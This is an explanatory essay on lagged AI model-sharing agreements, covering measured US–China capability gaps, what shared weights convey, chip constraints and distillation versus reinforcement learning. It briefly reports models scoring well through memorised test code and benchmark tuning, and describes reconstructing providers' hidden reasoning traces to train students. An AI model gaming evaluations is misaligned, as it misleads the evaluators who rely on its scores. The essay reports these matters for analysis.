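# How far a shared older AI model helps its recipient catch up

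## The agreed lag and what a shared model contains

Under a proposed lagged sharing agreement, a company or state that leads in artificial intelligence would give a rival each generation of its AI models, the large trained programs behind products such as ChatGPT, after a set delay of, say, twelve months. The rival would get the technology but stay behind, and so would have less reason to race. No leader seems to have made such an agreement yet. Most of the evidence on what a recipient could do with an older model comes from Chinese developers who trained their own models on the output of American ones. Their case is related but different, because they copied current models through paid access and were not given old ones.

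The *agreed lag* is the number of months between the leader's having a model and the recipient's receiving it. The leader cares more about the *gap*, which is the number of months since the leader first had a model as good as the recipient's current best. If the recipient only ran the models it received, the agreed lag would largely determine the gap. Suppose the leader finishes a new model every six months and the agreed lag is twelve. Each model is twelve months old when it arrives and eighteen months old when the next one replaces it, so the gap moves between twelve and eighteen months. But a recipient with a research programme will also train on the model, alter it and use it to help build the next one, and the agreed lag doesn't limit what the recipient builds.

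A lag of twelve months also contains more progress when the leader speeds up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, separates the calendar lag (the gap as defined above) from the capability gap, which is the absolute distance between the two sides, and from catch-up time, which is the number of months the leader could halt and still remain ahead. A *frontier month*, the amount of capability the leader adds in one calendar month, is a more convenient unit for the capability gap.

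In the paper's equations, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. If that fraction were a tenth, for example, a follower that did no research of its own would settle ten frontier months behind, because it would then gain one frontier month per month, the same pace as the leader. A gap that can hold steady like this without any agreement is the *gap without sharing*, and an agreed lag longer than that would give the recipient little. That gap may be short. According to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026), AI experts believe that the models anyone can download, the most popular of which are Chinese, trail the best American ones by only months.

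### Why a leader would hand anything over

The main theoretical case is Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), a working paper marked preliminary. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the paper's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear states share civilian technology with states that give up nuclear weapons.

In their model, two states have different amounts of AI knowledge. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which sometimes yields a discovery and sometimes a failure that harms both sides. One future discovery will be "transformative AI", though nobody knows which. The state that reaches it first gains a lasting advantage, and the other suffers a lasting loss. At the end of each period, the leader can share any part of the knowledge that the laggard lacks.

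Instead of racing, the two sides can agree to keep the distance between them constant. The laggard does no research, and the leader passes on one older unit of knowledge each time it makes a discovery. If either side breaks the terms, both return to racing permanently. The leader is guaranteed to arrive first and no longer has to fear accidents in the laggard's laboratories. The laggard keeps gaining knowledge without paying for research, and receives only what the leader has already tried out.

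Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would fail because the payments would not last. Once the leader is far enough ahead, the laggard can no longer credibly threaten to resume the race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to comply. This is the best argument for a fixed margin over a one-off gift.

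The margin has to be the right size, though. In one worked example with high stakes, both sides cooperate when the laggard is two units of knowledge behind. At one unit the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more the leader prefers to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It depends on how much both sides benefit from ordinary, near-term AI advances. When that benefit is small, a laggard that is far enough behind stays out of the race anyway, but when it is very large, no margin is wide enough to prevent a race.

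The model's weak point for judging whether the lag would hold is that the laggard does no research while the bargain lasts. The lag stays constant because of this and because the model assumes that one unit of knowledge received is worth exactly one unit. The model also assumes the same chance of discovery per period at every level of knowledge, so older technology never helps its owner find the next piece faster. An AI model that can write and debug research code makes that last assumption false. Stafford and Trager are not worried about small-scale cheating because they expect large-scale cheating to show up in hiring and purchases of resources. That seems less safe when the shared AI model can do part of the work of the new hires.

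### The nearest existing schemes

No fully worked-out scheme with a fixed delay seems to have been published. Stafford and Trager come nearest, suggesting in one sentence that the leader might hand over "all research product up to a certain date", which would include methods and findings as well as models. Later proposals for sharing the benefits of AI between states treat the model's age as one of several settings, along with monitoring, slower service and the power to cut off access, and mention models one to three generations old. The length of a lag measured in generations depends on how often the leader releases models, so a two-generation lag halves if the leader starts releasing them twice as often.

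Companies have made looser promises of the same kind. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025, it planned to publish earlier versions of Grok once the newest was "fully mature", according to the Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals*. A year later, Musk was still answering "Yes" when asked whether Grok 3 would be released openly, according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). This is hardly an agreed lag, because xAI decides when its own newer model is mature. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 had a different purpose. OpenAI later told a US government consultation that it had released a family of models step by step to watch for misuse, and published the full model when it saw no significant misuse.

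Governments have tried to keep a fixed lead when exporting technology. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), President Biden's adviser described the earlier American approach as a "sliding scale" on which the country needed to stay only "a couple of generations ahead", and said that it no longer suited the strategic environment. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a return to a fixed advantage, this time in computing power, by pegging the quality of exported chips to the performance of the chips that China makes itself. An agreed lag instead sets the shared model by what the leader had at an earlier date, regardless of what the recipient already has, so the model may be a large improvement for the recipient or none.

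*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on whether developers should publish powerful models, gives a sensible way to measure such an improvement. The method is to estimate, for each party, how long it would need to find an adequate substitute if the leader withheld the model, and how much capability the release would add over a stated period. A well-funded competitor could get a substitute in several ways, including stealing the model, copying it through paid access or using a comparable foreign model.

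### How developers build a model

A language model is a very large network of numbers, called *weights*, which start out random. *Pre-training* adjusts them by having the network predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and computer code. This has traditionally been the largest single computation in building a model, with thousands of specialised chips, linked by fast connections, running together for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue any passage plausibly, but it makes a poor assistant because it may respond to a question with more questions of the same sort instead of answering it.

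*Post-training* turns the pre-trained model into a useful product. Developers show the model good answers and adjust it towards the answers that people, or other models, prefer. This part needs comparatively little computing, and the expense is in obtaining good examples. Post-training now also includes a lot of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ways of working more likely. A typical task is a programming problem with automatic tests. Most of the computing for reinforcement learning goes into generating the attempts, which is easier to spread across loosely connected chips than pre-training is. Reinforcement learning's share of total computing has grown fast since late 2024, and for some models it seems to have approached that of pre-training.

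The last item is the *scaffold*, the software around a finished model that gives it tools, memory, retries or checks. It doesn't change the weights, so it needs no training run. It uses computing when the system runs, and trying a problem five times takes about five times as much as trying it once.

Developers also spend heavily on experiments that never become products, to find out which data mixture and settings work. Whoever receives the finished weights benefits from that spending without paying for it.

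The stages of development also matter for the wording of an agreement, because the leader could be said to "have" a model at more than one date. By Musk's account, Grok 3 finished pre-training in early January 2025, about six weeks before its launch. Counting the lag from launch instead of from the end of pre-training would therefore delay the handover by about six weeks.

### What the weights carry

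A recipient of the weights gets the finished model's capability, including whatever reinforcement learning added. It also learns the architecture, meaning how the network's parts connect, because the model can't be run without that knowledge. The recipient can run as many copies as its chips allow, in private and without a fee, and can retrain the model for any purpose. A contract might forbid some of this, but the leader has no technical means of taking the weights back.

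A developer that shares a model's weights keeps much of what it used to make them. It keeps the training data, apart from fragments that the model has memorised. It also keeps the *task environments*, which are the exercises and scoring programs used in reinforcement learning, and the recipes, which record what the model was trained on, in what order and with what settings, and which attempts failed. The recipient doesn't get the engineers' experience of keeping a huge training run from collapsing, or any chips. For catching up, the weights are the finished product and the leader keeps the blueprint, which is nearly the reverse of CNN's comparison of downloadable models to a blueprint and closed ones to a finished product.

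New architectures and better optimisation algorithms (the methods for adjusting weights in training) are easy to communicate, according to a footnote in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a US–Chinese deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Huge libraries of reinforcement-learning environments, methods that work only at great scale, and the joint design of hardware and software are harder to pass on. The part of the recipe that shared weights reveal, the architecture, therefore tends to spread even without a transfer. The leader keeps the environments, although the recipient does get a model that has already learned from them.

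A supplement to the scenario, the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, favours the reverse arrangement, in which nearly all research is published and the weights are locked up, together with much of the training data. One of its safeguards relies on models being much larger than algorithms. It caps the data leaving a research site at about one megabyte per second, which is enough for almost all algorithms to get out. A one-terabyte model would take up the whole channel for about twelve days.

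The plan's "very rough" guess is that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under this regime. The figure falls to 47% if researchers work inside a guarded site and periodically leave it, and to 14% if they cannot leave or send information out. The plan says it was not written by security experts, so these numbers deserve little weight. If they are even roughly right, a third of progress would not leak even under near-total openness, which supports the idea that a leader can share a great deal and keep a lead. They would also mean that a leader sharing only old weights would still leak some current research, so the recipient would never depend on the old model alone.

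### Three forms of sharing

Handing over a model can mean quite different things.

| Form | What the recipient can do | What the leader keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the finished model | Run, study, copy and retrain it in private | Data, environments, recipes |
| Weights of the model before post-training | The same, after supplying its own post-training and reinforcement learning | The above, plus everything the later stages added |
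| Hosted access | Send requests and use the answers | The weights themselves, usage records, and the power to slow or end the service |

A model shared before post-training saves the recipient the great expense of pre-training, but the recipient still has to do the post-training, for which it may lack environments. This might barely hold back a laboratory that is good at post-training, but a weaker one might be unable to make the model useful.

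With hosted access, the leader runs the model on its own machines. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, this lets the leader monitor use and withdraw access, but it may expose the user's prompts to the provider. A rival state will be reluctant to reveal its research plans this way. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would partly address this problem by letting models run without any record of what users ask, but only if they are behind the frontier.

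Having a model's weights does not guarantee that the recipient can make much use of them. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes making a system's components available from making them accessible, which also requires resources and usability. A recipient with a large model's weights but few chips has little access in this sense.

A recipient can gain from the older model in several ways, and the form of sharing determines which are available. It can run the model unchanged, which helps only if its own best model is worse. It can train a new model on the old one's output, either by *distillation*, in which the new model learns to reproduce the old one's answers, or by having the old model write and grade *synthetic data*. If it has the weights, it can train the model further with newer methods, and under any form of sharing it can add a better scaffold. It can also use the model as a research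 assistant to speed up the rest of its work. That possibility has led to a dispute over whether rivals should have the same research-capable model at all.

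## The gap without sharing

An older model helps a recipient only if it is better than what the recipient can already build, download or rent. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, one whose developer has published its weights, and the strongest of these now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). So a recipient with enough chips is never further behind than the best open-weight model, however weak its own laboratories are. Renting the leader's current model can bring it closer still, but the provider can end the service, and the leading American developers forbid rivals to train on their models' answers.

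Most measurements from 2026 compare closed American models, which customers can rent but not download, with either Chinese or open-weight models. These two groups largely overlap, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

### From test scores to months

The first step is to put all the models on one scale. Developers and evaluators test models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score, but benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Evaluators get round this with item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the simplest version:

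p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that a model solves a task, θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. On CAISI's published scale, each 200-point increase triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, so if Opus solves a task half the time, DeepSeek should solve it about a quarter of the time.

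The second step turns a score into a date. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) expresses the gap as D − T, where D is the day the follower's model came out and T is the first day any closed model had scored at least as high.

T is hard to measure precisely because developers release models every few weeks or months and the scores rarely match. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a widely used scale published by the research group Epoch AI, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November, so the leaders passed Kimi's level between those releases. The gap was therefore between five and about eight months, and assuming steady progress between the two releases gives nearly seven. A gap computed from a single model is also rough because the model's score is uncertain.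 Epoch's range for Kimi runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a model that OpenAI released three days after Kimi.

### Looking back and looking forward

The gap defined earlier is the *backward-looking gap*, or how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level. The *forward-looking gap* is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present best.

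Suppose the leader scores 160 and has been gaining two points a month, while the follower scores 148 and gains one and a half. The leader was at 148 six months ago, so the backward-looking gap is six months. The follower needs eight months to gain the other 12 points, so the forward-looking gap is eight months. If the leader now releases a model that scores 170, the backward-looking gap is still six months, but the forward-looking gap rises to almost fifteen.

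The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July 2026, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, or about six months behind when comparing trend lines instead of single releases. Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, did not change those figures. But on the same trend lines, Chinese models would not reach Mythos Preview's estimated score until March 2027, eleven months after its announcement and nearly eight months after scaling01 wrote. The forecast assumes that both sides continue at their past pace, and its 90% range runs from December 2026 to June 2027.

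The backward-looking gap is the right one to compare with an agreed lag, because both measure the age of a leader's model. The forward-looking gap matters more to a leader that wants to know how long it could pause.

### The 2026 measurements

Epoch's general figure averages the lag of the best open-weight models over January to May 2026. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, all chosen in advance, and did the same for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The comparison by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) covers only skill in cyberattacks, as does Barry's later one for Epoch, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also includes a test of visual reasoning using photographs of furniture assembly.

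In an interview with Froman (2026), *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says that China is managing to stay around six to eight months behind. He gives no method for the number and argues for tighter export controls, so it is best read as an informed opinion.

| 2026 | Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
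| 1 May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 |
| 29 May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, general index | 4 on average |
| June | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 |
| 8 July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
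| After Kimi K3's release | McGuire, in Froman | Chinese models generally | 6 to 8 |
| 23 September | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, visual reasoning | About 7 |
| 16 October | Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* presents the October figure as a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, but the figure covers only cyber skills. It means that GLM-5.3 matches closed models from six or seven months earlier, and it doesn't show how long Zhipu will need to match Opus 5.5.

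Epoch's four-month figure looks low. In the same finding, Epoch reports an average gap of 8 index points and likens it to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. By scaling01's estimate, OpenAI gains about 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points would take nearly seven months.

### Why the measurements disagree

Most of the spread in estimates of the gap comes from the choice of benchmarks. In the same week, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on one index and about five months behind on another. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's method instead adjusts for how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones.

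Longer tasks seem to widen the gap. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on AISI's 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to a model released 4.3 months earlier. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry an attack through many stages, its closest match was released about seven months earlier. A joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one such attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. McGuire cites this assessment when putting the gap at about six months, though its text gives scores and does not state the gap in months.

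A gap in percentage points is even less useful. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports an October analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence, in which DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's scored 83.4. When a test has a maximum score, results bunch together as models approach it. The number of months those 2.3 points represent depends on how long the leader took to gain them.

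The measured gap also depends on release dates, because it grows between the follower's releases and shrinks with each new one. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro to be eight months behind in spring and GLM-5.2 six months behind in early summer. Part of that decrease may only reflect the timing of the two releases.

The follower may also have trained its model to do well on the tests. V4 Pro matched models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but on CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has not published, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its unpublished test.

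This doesn't have to be deliberate. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which the model had to find flaws that the testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model remembered from training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation distorts the gap only if it inflates one side's scores more. CAISI's results suggest that it inflates open models' scores more, which is a reason to trust unpublished tests over published ones. On that basis, six to eight months is a better estimate of the general gap in mid-2026 than four.

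### Models the leader has not released

All these figures count from public releases, but developers' own staff use models before customers do. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected cyber defenders. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had used a model of that name since 24 February, though possibly not the same version. Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same estimated capability, went on public sale around 9 June. A twelve-month lag at this capability level could therefore end in February, April or June 2027, depending on which date the agreement uses.

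The choice of starting date also changes the measured gap. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic in late September, says that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, had strong abilities to build complete cyber exploits on its own. It does not claim that the two were equal. If they are roughly comparable, Zhipu caught up less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but about seven months after Anthropic's staff had it.

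The follower holds models back too, so the correction runs both ways:

true gap = public gap + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the public gap is six months, and the leader holds models for three months before release while the follower holds them for one, the true gap is eight months. The leader probably holds its models longer at present. Froman notes in the interview that the leading American companies are not releasing their most advanced models publicly, and scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month.

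An agreement should therefore count the lag from the leader's first internal use of a model. If it counted from release, the leader could lengthen the lag by delaying release and would never have to share a model it didn't release.

### Three cases

Suppose that on 20 April 2026 OpenAI had owed its older models to a recipient that could already download Kimi K2.6, with its score of 151.6. Counting from public release and using Epoch's scores, three different lags would have produced these results:

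| Agreed lag | Best standard OpenAI model due | Score | Against Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | o3 | 147.3 | Worse |
| 8 months | GPT-5 | 150.0 | About equal |
| 4 months | GPT-5.2 | 153.7 | Better |

When the agreed lag is longer than the gap without sharing, the recipient gains almost nothing from running o3. The older model might still do better at some particular task or provide more training data, but the recipient already had a better model overall. So agreeing to a twelve-month lag does not give the leader a twelve-month lead. The gap stays at about seven months, and the recipient has little reason to give anything up in return.

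**GPT-5 and the recipient's best model are about equal.** Sharing GPT-5 would not have given the recipient a better model, but it would have saved work. A recipient that can count on a model of this quality arriving on schedule can stop paying to train its own and use the chips for something else. It also gets a second model with different strengths. The exact lag hardly matters here, because any lag between about four and a half and eight months would have delivered GPT-5 or GPT-5.1, which score almost the same.

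**The agreed lag is shorter.** Sharing GPT-5.2 would have immediately cut the gap from nearly seven months to a little over four, the model's age on that day. The recipient would then have started its own work from that higher level.

The same sharing agreement can help a recipient in one field but not in another. GLM-5.2 was about six months behind the leading American models overall and about four months behind in cyber, so in June 2026 a five-month-old American model would have been better than GLM-5.2 in general but probably not in cyber.

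The gap without sharing can also change while an agreement runs. Today's gap depends partly on Chinese developers copying current American models, and Tom's Hardware reported in November that it could widen to nine months as copying becomes harder. Researchers cited in a 2026 podcast episode by 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, estimate that China should be about 13 months behind on computing power alone. If the gap grew to 13 months, sharing with a twelve-month lag, which adds nothing today, would fall under the third case. A leader that prevents copying therefore makes its older models more valuable to the recipient.

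### Chips

The recipient also needs hardware. Running GLM-5 takes roughly 1,490 gigabytes of memory, according to freeCodeCamp, so a laptop with 32 gigabytes would hold about 2% of it. Storing each weight less precisely can halve the memory needed, and CAISI ran GLM-5.2 this way because Zhipu itself seems to do so. But models are growing. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, and Mythos is rumoured to have about 10 trillion. A state could easily afford the chips for one copy, but running thousands of copies at a useful speed would be difficult.

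The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power and produces about 50 times as much, 80,000 Hours reports. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a smaller gap of about seven times, with 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 having gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's excludes what Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and Singapore. Either gap is large enough to limit what a recipient could do with the same model. If a leader used a tenth of its chips to run a model for its own researchers, a recipient with a sixteenth as many chips would need 1.6 times its whole stock to match it.

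Retraining a large model takes a lot of computing because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, and running a larger model takes more computing. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that post-training grew from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026, while pre-training fell from 67% to 7%. To improve a shared model further, a recipient has to use the kind of computing it is short of.

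Finished weights are also more attractive to a recipient with few chips, because it saves a larger share of its budget by not training the model itself. It may still prefer its own model for everyday work if that model is cheaper to run. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar capability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them.

Chinese developers make up part of the shortage with American hardware. By the end of 2027 American chips will supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours, and companies rent many of them abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on hard drives in their suitcases, to use about 300 servers they had rented there. A recipient could take a shared model's weights abroad in the same way, but the leader's government can restrict these rentals. After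 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules in 2026, Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases because it had lost access to advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

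## Training a new model on the shared model's output

A recipient that holds the older model's weights can already run the model, so training a copy adds nothing. Distillation, which trains a new model on the older one's output, helps this recipient only if it wants the ability in a different model, either one that needs less compute to run or a larger or newer one that might end up better than the original. For a customer who rents the model, distillation is the only way to keep any of the ability once the service ends. Nearly all the published experiments study either such customers or developers shrinking their own models, so they give only indirect evidence about a recipient that holds the weights.

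### How a student learns from a teacher

The model that supplies the examples is the *teacher*, and the model in training is the *student*. In the simplest kind of distillation, the recipient has the teacher answer a large set of questions and trains the student to predict those answers word by word, much as in pre-training. (Models actually work with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.) Training tries to reduce a number called the loss, which for each word is

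loss = −ln q(w)

where q(w) is the probability that the student gave to the word w that the teacher wrote. A student that gave the word a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and one that gave it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.

The text records only the word that the teacher picked, but the teacher had a probability for every possible next word. A recipient that can see these probabilities can train the student to match them all. The usual loss for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

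KL(p‖q) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w) / q(w))

where p(w) is the teacher's probability and the sum runs over all possible next words. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise.

Suppose both models are solving an equation, the solution so far reads "First we", and only three words could follow:

| Next word | Teacher's probability, p | Student's probability, q | ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|
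| factor | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.10 |
| expand | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| guess | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.61 |

Weighting the last column by the teacher's probabilities gives a loss of 0.50. If training moves the student to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.04. A student that trained only on text would see a single word here, probably "factor", and would learn nothing about the other two. But Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) prove in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that training on the teacher's text is a noisy version of matching its probabilities, and that on average both push the student in the same direction. A recipient with the probabilities therefore needs fewer samples, but one with enough text could do without them.

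Both methods train the student only on text that the teacher wrote, so when the student later makes a mistake of its own, it has to continue from a flawed partial solution unlike anything it has seen. *On-policy distillation* addresses this by having the student write the text, while the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each of the student's words. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) describes a form that minimises the same divergence with the two models swapped, KL(q‖p). Each word the student writes then gets the score in the last column of the table, which is 1.10 for "factor" and −1.61 for "guess". Because the student writes "guess" half the time, its average score is −0.59, and training raises the average towards zero.

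Swapping the models changes what the student learns. The first version penalizes the student for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write, so the student spreads its probability widely, including over some wrong answers. The swapped version penalizes it for writing things the teacher is unlikely to write, so it concentrates on a few safe choices. Javaheri and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong score behaves like the swapped version.

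### What the weights add to paid access

On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Paid services generally don't supply these. At most, they list a few likely alternatives to the words in their own answers. Whoever holds the weights can compute the probabilities for any text. However, different model families split text into different tokens, so a teacher's probabilities don't correspond to those of a student from another family. A recipient could avoid this problem by building its next model on the leader's token vocabulary, which has to come with the weights.

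The holder of the weights also sees the model's full reasoning traces, the written steps it produces before its answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers only a summary. Javaheri and colleagues tested how much these summaries conceal. Their student was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta with about 3 billion weights. For each of roughly 8,000 maths questions, a second small model used the teacher's summary and final answer to write a plausible full trace. The researchers trained the student on these reconstructions, then with reinforcement learning.

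The first experiment used an open teacher, whose real traces were available for comparison. On the two harder test sets, the student averaged 16.1% after reinforcement learning alone. It averaged 21.5% when distillation on the real traces came first, and 21.8% when distillation on the reconstructed traces came first. After a second round of distillation and reinforcement learning, the student trained on real traces was slightly ahead, at about 24% against 22%.

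The team then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. It also recovered the hidden traces of Claude and GPT-5 mini by a separate method, and the student did about as well when trained on the reconstructions as on the originals. The team had no hidden traces from Gemini for this comparison. The student gained nothing when the second model wrote its traces without seeing the summaries, so the gain came from the commercial models.

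This result may understate the value of full traces, because the questions were easy for these teachers. At the setting used, half of Claude's hidden traces were no longer than 175 tokens, about a short paragraph, so a summary couldn't leave much out. On a problem that takes the teacher tens of thousands of tokens, a summary would probably lose much more, and the holder of the weights would have a larger advantage.

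Penaloza and colleagues found a similar result for *agents*, models that carry out a task over many steps using tools. Providers of commercial agents show the agents' actions but hide their reasoning. The team gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a successful agent's list of actions as a hint. The model with the hint taught the same model without it, and both trained together. On tests of travel planning and retail customer service, this beat the standard method of training on full traces and then applying reinforcement learning. Customers can therefore use better training methods to make up for some of what providers withhold.

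Unlimited queries matter less than one might expect, at least for post-training. DeepSeek trained its best-known small models on only about 800,000 examples curated with its R1 model, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). If each example were 10,000 tokens long, the set would total 8 billion tokens and cost $80,000 at an assumed price of $10 per million. A trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training would cost $10 million at that price. A well-funded laboratory could afford either amount, though a provider might well notice a customer buying a trillion tokens and cut off its access.

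The main advantage of having the weights is that nobody can cut off the supply of output. But the recipient has to generate that output on its own chips, whereas a paying customer uses the provider's. If the recipient is short of chips, hosted access to the old model, with permission to train on its output, might be more useful than the weights.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

A teacher model is worth having only if the recipient couldn't get equally good results by reinforcement learning alone. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct comparison at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. Alibaba started with a model with 8 billion weights that had already trained on a larger Qwen model's text. It trained one copy further with reinforcement learning and another with on-policy distillation, using only maths and programming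 questions. Computing time is measured in GPU hours, meaning one specialised chip running for one hour.

| 8-billion-weight student | AIME 2025 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 42.8 | 42.0 | 55.6 | |
| With reinforcement learning | 55.5 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 65.5 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

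Distillation did better on every test with a tenth of the compute. The 1,800 hours leave out the compute used to make the teacher, which had itself been trained with reinforcement learning. That is a large omission for a developer starting from nothing, but a recipient of a shared model doesn't have to train the teacher.

DeepSeek's comparison in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) supports the same conclusion. The company trained two models from the same Qwen base with 32 billion weights, one by reinforcement learning alone and the other on R1's answers. Across four tests of maths, science and programming, the model trained on R1's answers averaged 71.55 and the other 58.45. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 questions from an American school maths competition, the scores were 72.6 and 47.0. DeepSeek added that going beyond existing abilities may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

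In September 2026, Javaheri and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. They took eight base models and trained each one by distillation and by reinforcement learning, on the same maths questions. The teacher was usually a Qwen model with 14 billion weights that had been through reinforcement learning. Where they had enough computing, they also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The scores are averages over three maths tests:

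| Base model (billions of weights) | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | |
| Qwen2.5-Math (7) | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
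| Llama 3.1 (8) | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | |
| Gemma (2) | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Reinforcement learning worked better than training on the teacher's examples in seven of eight cases. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math, which tended to write Python code and then make up its output. Reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency because it often led to the right answer, while training on the teacher's examples, which contained no code, removed it.

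### What may reconcile the results

The two studies use "distillation" to mean different things. Javaheri and colleagues trained on the teacher's text, with one answer per question and a single pass through the data. Qwen's successful low-compute run used on-policy distillation with the teacher's probabilities. That run also started from a model already trained on a teacher's text, so Qwen compared two ways of continuing after distillation and didn't test reinforcement learning on its own. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other.

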